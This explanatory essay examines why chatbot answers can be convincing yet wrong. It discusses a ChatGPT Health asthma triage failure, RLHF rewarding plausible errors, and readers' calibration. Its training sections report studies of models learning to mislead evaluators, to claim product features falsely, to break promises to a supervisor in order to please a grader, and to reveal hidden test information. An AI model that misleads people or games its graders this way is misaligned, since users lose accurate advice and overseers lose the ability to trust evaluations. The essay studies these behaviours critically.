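# Convincing AI advice and its accuracy: why errors are hardest to spot in fields the user does not know

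## What it means for convincingness and accuracy to come apart

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. People ask these chatbots about symptoms, contracts and quarrels with relatives. Readers can easily confuse how convincing an answer is with whether it is correct. Those who know the field can check the answer against their own knowledge, but others have little to judge it by except the answer itself, and an LLM can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

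In one example, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for twelve hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have brought only partial relief. The patient pastes new test results from an online portal into ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot, and asks how urgently to act. The reply is calm and specific: the patient can still speak in full sentences and is not straining the neck muscles to breathe, so "it doesn't appear immediately life-threatening", and the patient should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

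The right answer was to go to the emergency department at once. Much of the evidence comes from one blood test, which showed a carbon dioxide pressure of 46 mmHg. The normal range ends at about 45, so the result looks only slightly high to a lay reader, but a doctor would recognise that the patient's fast breathing should have lowered carbon dioxide substantially and that it has risen instead. Together with low oxygen and a weak outward breath (320 litres a minute, against a personal best of 520), this is a sign of approaching respiratory failure.

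The reply is real, but Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) invented the patient for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, to test whether the tool would judge urgency correctly. They ran the scenario 32 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex and leaving out the test results in half the runs, and 28 of the answers were not urgent enough. Yet for stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool recommended the emergency department in all 128 runs. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from the researchers' own institution, adds that in the asthma scenario the tool mentioned early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting.

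This result comes from one scenario, tested over three days in January 2026, and the researchers made the tool pick one of four options without asking any questions. It doesn't give a general error rate for medical questions. No patients read the replies, so nobody knows how many would have stayed at home. But a patient reading one would have had no obvious way to tell from the wording that the tool usually got this question wrong.

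### Terms

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that are correct by a standard independent of the reader. In the asthma case, three physicians set the standard. They rated the urgency of every scenario separately and then settled their differences, using published guidelines as evidence.

*Convincingness* is how strongly an answer leads readers to believe it or act on it, whether or not it is correct. Measuring it requires testing people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability and rate their confidence. They then discussed some of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. The researchers measured how far participants' confidence had moved towards the LLM's position and whether they had adopted it. Both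 measures can be high for a false position. They matter because, as Jones and colleagues point out, an unreliable system does harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice.

*Decoupling* is a change in convincingness without a matching change in accuracy. Suppose a developer makes a chatbot's answers longer and better organised, and readers believe them more. Convincingness and accuracy have decoupled if the same number of answers are correct as before, but not if accuracy has risen to the same degree.

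The remaining terms describe the reader. *Calibration* is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to believe correct answers more than incorrect ones. *Overreliance* means accepting an answer when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one when it is right. Overreliance gets most of the attention, partly because the cases are vivid. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a ChatGPT user who followed advice on reducing salt and ended up in hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning). But the same paper notes that rejecting a tool's advice can also have consequences, and a patient who ignores a correct instruction to go to the emergency department may be harmed just as badly.

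### Three readers of the same model

Calibration and discrimination sound alike, but a reader can have either one without the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three people read all 100 answers and estimate how likely each one is to be correct.

| | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
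|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Reader 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Reader 3 | 85% | 60% | 80% | 0 points | 25 points |

Overconfidence here is average confidence minus accuracy. Discrimination is average confidence in the right answers minus average confidence in the wrong ones. Reader 3's average confidence is (80 × 85 + 20 × 60) / 100 = 80.

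Reader 1 overestimates the model and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Reader 2 judges the model's overall accuracy correctly but is no better at telling them apart. Reader 2 is the best calibrated of the three in the strict sense, because exactly 80% of the answers this reader rates at 80% are right. Reader 3's ratings match the model's accuracy only on average, since the answers rated 85% are all right and those rated 60% are all wrong, but they are still the most useful. The Brier score, a common measure of such judgements, is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Reader 1 scores 0.17, Reader 2 scores 0.16 and Reader 3 scores 0.09. Correcting Reader 1's overconfidence therefore lowers the score by only 0.01, while Reader 3's discrimination between right and wrong answers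 nearly halves it.

The difference between the readers affects which answers they act on. Suppose each reader follows any answer they believe at 70% or more. Readers 1 and 2 follow all 100, including the 20 wrong ones, while Reader 3 follows only the 80 right ones. Suppose a warning label then lowers everyone's confidence by 12 points. Reader 1, at 78%, still follows everything. Reader 2 drops to 68% and follows nothing, which replaces 20 cases of overreliance with 80 of underreliance. Reader 3, at 73% for the right answers and 48% for the wrong ones, still follows only the right ones. A reader without discrimination can only swap one kind of error for the other. But even Reader 3 rejects every answer if the stakes are so high that this reader wants 95% confidence before acting.

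*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who search for information with chatbots. Participants who trusted chatbots more, felt more familiar with the topic, or thought the question was easy for a chatbot did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These attitudes made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether or not it was right.

Actual readers are rarely as helpless as Reader 2. *But it sounded confident*, which tested how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot, concluded that participants generally recognised accurate advice and often, but not always, spotted inaccurate advice. They were more likely to miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or did not seem very risky, which describes the asthma attack much better than a stroke.

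Better models reduce this problem but do not remove it. Someone who believes every answer from a model that is right 98 times in 100 makes two mistakes, rather than the twenty they would make with a model that is right 80 times in 100. But they are no better able to tell which two answers are wrong, and if one of them concerns a breathing emergency, the 98 correct answers do not make up for it.

### How developers make a chatbot

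Developers first train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to predict text. The network assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. After training on an enormous body of writing, the network can continue almost any text in a fitting style. It has also learned many facts, because facts help with prediction, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with examples of good answers. They then have it produce many answers of its own and reinforce the ones that score well. For some questions, a program or an answer key can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that must pass a test. These scores track correctness about as well as the check does. For other questions,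 the score comes from people who compare answers, or from a second model trained to predict those people's preferences. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and its scores track correctness only as far as those people can recognise it.

### Three problems that are not the same

Fabrication, also called hallucination or confabulation, is the best-known fault of chatbots. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment, describes it as factually wrong information that sounds plausible and authoritative. That definition includes convincingness, but a fabrication can also be unconvincing. A chatbot may invent a court case that any lawyer would immediately recognize as fake. An answer can also mislead with true statements. The asthma patient's neck muscles were not straining, according to the patient's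 own message, but the reply gave that fact too much weight. A reader who checked the reply for invented facts could have found nothing wrong.

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or excessive validation. It can make an answer more welcome and so more convincing, but a user may also notice the flattery and discount the answer. Readers can also believe a wrong answer that contains no flattery. The triage experiment separates sycophancy from other errors fairly well. Half the prompts included a statement that might sway the judgement, such as someone playing the symptoms down. In borderline cases, where physicians would accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, recommendations shifted in 32 of 240 answers with such a statement and in 8 of 240 without one. This shift resembles sycophancy, but the tool also underestimated the asthma attack when the prompt contained no opinion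 to agree with.

Deception is intended only if someone, or arguably something, aims to create a false belief. In some of their conversations, Jones and colleagues instructed an LLM to argue for the wrong answer. Its arguments could still be unconvincing, because some false positions were hard for it to defend coherently. Convincingness and accuracy can diverge without any intention to mislead. It could be enough that a developer wants clear, friendly answers and raters honestly prefer them.

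### How many people ask

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. The most recent exact shares are from June 2025, when practical guidance made up 29% of messages and information-seeking 24% (up from 14% earlier), according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI describes the newer data as a shift from asking questions to getting tasks done. People do use the chatbot mainly for tasks at work, but asking is still the largest category outside work.

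*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides a partial check on the company's account. It draws on the complete chat histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 202,590 conversations in all. Personal matters made up 55–64% of conversations in each country. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users sought information fell only modestly, and the share in which they gave the chatbot a task did not grow. The participants did paid online micro-work and agreed to share their histories for money, so they do not represent their countries or the world. Still, their histories give little sign that people have stopped asking ChatGPT for information.

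Surveys can reach people who don't appear in chat logs. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day. In the Pew Research Center's (2026) breakdown of the same survey, 42% of all adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Since only about half of adults used chatbots, about two in five users sought medical advice from them.

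Many people also read LLM answers without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. These summaries can also be convincing but wrong. Search Engine Journal describes a Guardian investigation in which a Google summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, though it sounds sensible to most readers. Google disputes the reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual.

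Many of these questions come when there is nobody else to ask. Seven in ten healthcare conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI findings reported in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first weeks. None of these figures measures how often the asker could have judged the answer, because the standard categories are too broad. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observe that "practical guidance" does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice.

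## How training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct

Text prediction, the first stage of a chatbot's training, produces a model that writes well even on subjects it has learned little about. In the second stage, developers reinforce the answers that score well. This can improve the writing, the accuracy or both, depending on who or what gives the scores.

### Style from every page, facts from a few

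A network that learns to predict text picks up style from almost everything in its training data. Pages about a rare liver disease, mortgage law and football all show how to put sentences and explanations together, but only the first teaches anything about the liver. If the data include a million pages of medical writing, and three of them mention that two particular drugs are dangerous together, the network gets a million examples of how medical explanations sound but only three of that fact. It ends up about equally fluent across subjects while its knowledge is patchy, and readers cannot tell from the prose where the gaps are.

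In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three popular chatbots in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The answers included "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three answers were wrong, but each was a plausible title for a computer science dissertation.

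The paper also proves that errors like this should appear even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. The model's own probabilities can serve as its answers: a statement counts as "judged true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability, namely 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues then show that

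error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. Training on prediction pushes δ towards zero, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would predict the text better. For a birthday, the term before δ is also tiny, since there are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. This means only the first term matters. A model that cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones gets about half of the test wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it writes are wrong.

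A statistical result from Alan Turing helps estimate how many facts are like this. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because his birthday appears many times in the text.

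This bound covers arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays and, to some extent, filing deadlines and maximum doses. In the asthma case, by contrast, anyone who understands why fast breathing lowers carbon dioxide can work out what a raised reading means. Models can get patterns wrong too, but better models can fix those errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

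The proof does not make fabrication inevitable either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. Such a program would be very bad at predicting text, so the first stage of training does not produce one, and any similar tendency to say "I don't know" has to come later.

### Tests that reward a guess

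Developers try to reduce fabrication in the second stage, but they judge their models largely by tests on which guessing raises the score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that bluffs will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

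*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes discouraging guesses by stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses 4 points on average.

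The argument shows which behaviour gets the best score, but not how many fabrications the scoring causes, and a developer can reward honesty about uncertainty whatever public benchmarks reward. However, there is some evidence that the second stage of training can destroy useful information. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was noticeably worse afterwards.

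### What approval rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that raters approve of. Raters usually approve of correct answers, so this can raise accuracy. But they also approve of some wrong answers, and RLHF rewards those in the same way.

Suppose non-expert raters approve 90% of correct answers, 50% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of clumsy wrong answers, such as those that contradict themselves. Expert raters approve the same percentages, except that they approve only 15% of the plausible wrong answers. Three models would then score as follows.

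| | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Clumsy and wrong | Approval from ordinary raters | Approval from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 66% | 59% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 74% | 60% |
| Model C | 65% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 69% | 63% |

Model A's 66% approval, for example, is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 10. Model B is no more accurate than A, but its approval is 8 points higher because its errors are all plausible. This is decoupling as defined earlier. Ordinary raters also prefer B to Model C, even though C is more accurate than both A and B and experts prefer it.

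B ranks above C if raters approve more than about 28% of plausible errors, and below C if they approve fewer. With ordinary raters, replacing a clumsy error with a correct answer raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points, while making the error plausible raises it by 40. Correcting the error raises approval more, but it may require knowledge the model doesn't have, whereas improving the wording may be easy. With experts, making the error plausible adds only 5 points.

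Real training adjusts one model in many small steps towards whatever has been scoring well, rather than choosing between three finished models. The approval rates here are also invented, and the same mechanism can reward other things that raters like, including sycophancy. Still, the example shows that training can favour a misleading model even if nobody wants one.

### The first direct test on people

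Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to test whether a standard training procedure makes human evaluators easier to fool. In earlier experiments, researchers had instead instructed models to deceive people or deliberately trained them on flawed rewards.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, from a reading test called QuALITY, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the second, from a programming benchmark called APPS, it had to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average). Both starting models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

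The reading task used two versions of the reward, one from a model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other from a model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers. In the programming task, the reward was given for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

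Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

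| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives the change for the reading task with the general reward as a fall of 1.8 points. The main result, in the last column, is that false positives rose by up to 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. That column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

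Laziness does not explain this, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). RLHF had changed the answers, much as if Model A in the example had become Model B. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence was more relevant. One evaluator who accepted a wrong answer cited its statistics, which the model had made up. The wrong programs became harder to read and passed every test evaluators thought to write.

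Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two tasks, did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, and let evaluators judge only whether an answer was correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for the reading task and reported a bigger problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the passages were cut so short during training that in roughly 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

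Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, giving both models the full text and using a newer base model that could handle it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned very little, though its accuracy did not fall. They suspect the programming task had a milder version of the same fault. Its training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

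Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because hurried human raters cannot check a long article either. But their paper did not mention this, and the limit makes the size of their effect a poor guide to what RLHF does when developers give the reward model the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their critique does not settle how the training affected human raters. The model that was right 72% of the time still made errors, and no one has measured how convincing those errors were.

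Together, the two experiments fit the approval example better than either does alone. A reward model that can consult the passage is closer to the expert rater, while one without it is closer to a layperson rating medical advice. Training a model to win the first kind's approval improved accuracy. Lay raters are common wherever the questions are hard, though commercial developers can and do hire specialists.

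### Ratings before and after the outcome

Even a careful rater may not know how advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see the prices, but only the assistant knows each product's features. The researchers trained small models on ratings given straight after the conversation, with another LLM playing the customer. As training went on, the ratings rose but the customers' actual benefit fell. The researchers then had 200 real people try the resulting assistants.

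People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 after the conversation. Once they learned whether the product had the feature they needed, their rating dropped to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. A second assistant, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, scored 3.69 before the outcome and 3.71 after, with a regret rate of 23%. The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the second, honest one.

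*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a model said a product had a requested feature before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the feature was missing, the model said the product had it in 11.8% of answers before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the model had no information either way, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

To check whether training had confused the model about the facts, the researchers also asked it the question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each option. These probabilities changed much less than its statements to customers did, which suggests that the model still largely had the information but its statements no longer reliably reflected it. This is worse for the reader than ordinary ignorance, but also more hopeful, because better training could use what the model already encodes.

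Both studies trained small models heavily on a narrow task with a customer who could not verify anything. They show one direction in which training can push a model, but many other pressures also shape commercial chatbots. Rewarding persuasion itself is an extreme version of this pressure. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training a model purely to shift a listener's beliefs raised its fabrications in one setting from about one per game to more than six.

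### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the rater with a program that checks each attempt. A plausible error then gets no more reward than a clumsy one, because neither gets any. Models A, B and C would score 60%, 60% and 65%, the same as their accuracy. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, this kind of reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding.

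However, the check has to be a good one. A score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing, as the benchmarks do. A program can also pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model to do the task or to please whatever is grading it. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. To distinguish them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents.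 For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behaviour had come to depend much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar trend. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its choices between other parties changed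 comparatively little.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. A model may behave quite differently in ordinary conversation. But if the habit of aiming for the grader's approval does carry over, it matters most where the grader is weakest. Such a model will write correct code when the tests are thorough, but when a person grades advice by impression, it will write convincing advice, which may be wrong.

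### Why personal advice is harder to check

When someone asks an AI whether to leave a partner, developers have no agreed answer to test the reply against. The outcome may take years, and the developers will probably never hear about it. Even if they do, no one can observe what would have happened after the opposite choice. The answer also often depends on facts that only one partner has described. Developers can still ask raters which reply they prefer, but that measures approval rather than correctness.

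Models seem to be weaker where success is hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence comes from open-ended AI research projects they gave to leading models, which produced papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. Newsroom America reports that METR's tests also found no useful work among the AI evaluations that models designed, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of this tests personal advice, though giving advice surely involves judging arguments.

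Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd argues that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to others, and that verifiability is a matter of degree. The last point is clearly right, and health advice illustrates it. Three physicians could agree on how urgent the asthma attack was, so a developer could put that case in a training set and reward the right answer. Whether an elderly parent should go through with an operation is partly checkable (the risks of surgery) and partly not (what the parent would find worth it).

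The disagreement is about speed, and Todd may well be right that accuracy on open-ended questions will rise quickly. Even if it does, readers may not be able to tell. In mathematics, a developer can publish a score that is meaningful even to people who cannot follow the proofs, but for advice about a marriage, the evidence of improvement would mostly be that people like the answers more.

### Which errors training removes

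Training after the first stage has reduced many kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF and related methods reduced fabrications, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that models had absorbed from their training text. Wen and colleagues found that when they rewarded actual correctness, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people much less often. In the shopping experiments, training on simulated outcomes also helped with questions unrelated to shopping. It raised the model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43.

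But training on raters' approval removes some errors more effectively than others. Model A was right 60% of the time, with 20 plausible and 20 clumsy errors in every 100 answers. If training corrects all the clumsy errors, because raters notice those, and none of the plausible ones, accuracy rises to 80%. The raters, however, now accept 50% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, because only the plausible ones are left. The number of wrong answers in every 100 halves from 40 to 20, while the number that raters accept falls only from 12 to 10.

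## What makes readers believe an answer

Readers who do not know the field can still see whether an answer is long, detailed, well explained and confident. In human advisers, these features are some evidence of knowledge, because a colleague who can give reasons and exact figures usually knows more than one who cannot.

A feature of an answer, such as detail, is evidence of correctness only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. Suppose a reader expects 60% of answers on some subject to be right, and human advisers go into detail in 70% of their right answers and 35% of their wrong ones. A detailed answer then doubles the odds that the adviser is right, from 60 to 40 to 120 to 40, which is a 75% chance. Now suppose a chatbot goes into detail in 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its detail is not evidence of correctness, so the best estimate stays at 60%. A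 reader who still treats detail as they would in a person's answer will be 75% confident in almost every answer, which is 15 points too high, and will be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information *processing fluency*. Many things that affect it have nothing to do with whether the information is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between text and background, the font, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent. The theory is that people notice the ease but not its cause, and may mistake it for a sign that the statement is true.

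*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in colours that stood out against the white background, such as blue and red, and others in paler colours, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

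The colour effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect, about 0.49 across 70 studies. The colour effect may also be less reliable than it once seemed. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. When they pooled their results with earlier ones, the effect looked weaker than researchers had thought.

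A similar finding about wording has not held up as well. In a 2010 experiment with 46 people, concrete sentences ("The Roe River flows into the Missouri River") seemed truer than abstract ones ("The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River"), with an effect of 0.48. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in classrooms and once online, and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

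These experiments used single sentences of trivia, and a well-organised page of advice may affect readers differently. But the experiments give little reason to think that ease of reading explains much of people's trust in chatbots, which show right and wrong answers in the same typeface anyway.

### How much readers think a model knows

Length and stated certainty have larger effects. The most detailed measurements come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), which compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence.

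A model's internal confidence is a number that users normally never see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the model the question and its options, recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and scaled the four to add up to 1. If a model gives A 60%, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%, with the remaining 10% spread over other text, its confidence in A is 60/90, or 67%. For open questions, which have no options, the model first gave a short answer. The researchers then showed it the question with that answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true", scaled in the same way.

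The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, with a median age of 34. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and also chose an answer themselves. Others got trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Most participants knew too little to answer the academic questions without help. All three models are old, and current ones would get many more of the questions right.

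Steyvers and colleagues scored both the readers and the models in two ways. To measure calibration, they sorted the estimates into bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of estimates in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

The discrimination score is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one received more confidence. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the three imaginary readers, Reader 2 has a calibration error of 0, the best possible, and Reader 3 has perfect discrimination but a calibration error of 0.24.

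| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
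| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scores separated the two much better, but that information did not reach readers. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were no better at judging the answers than those who rated it lower.

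Readers mostly erred by being overconfident, but the choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. The researchers deliberately picked many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those used in the experiment, so someone with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap, because PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the large sample (51%), and readers had the largest calibration error with PaLM 2.

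### Longer answers and franker ones

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers in nine versions, in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," had about nine words.

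Readers had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and the least confidence in answers with none. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for this ability, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference consistent with chance. The underlying answers were the same at every length, so longer explanations raised confidence without any change in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length itself as a sign of accuracy.

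Researchers have offered two guesses about why a model that is internally unsure writes confident explanations. Raters prefer longer, more detailed answers, so RLHF may have taught models to write them. Or the confidence may come from text prediction. Once a model has written "The answer is C", the most probable continuation is an argument for C, even if the model only slightly favored C over the alternatives.

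Stated certainty had a strong effect too. Readers were most confident when the model wrote that it was sure and least confident when it wrote that it was not. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when internal confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

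Readers' discrimination rose for all three models, as the last column of the table shows, and calibration error fell. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still higher than the 0.59 with default explanations.

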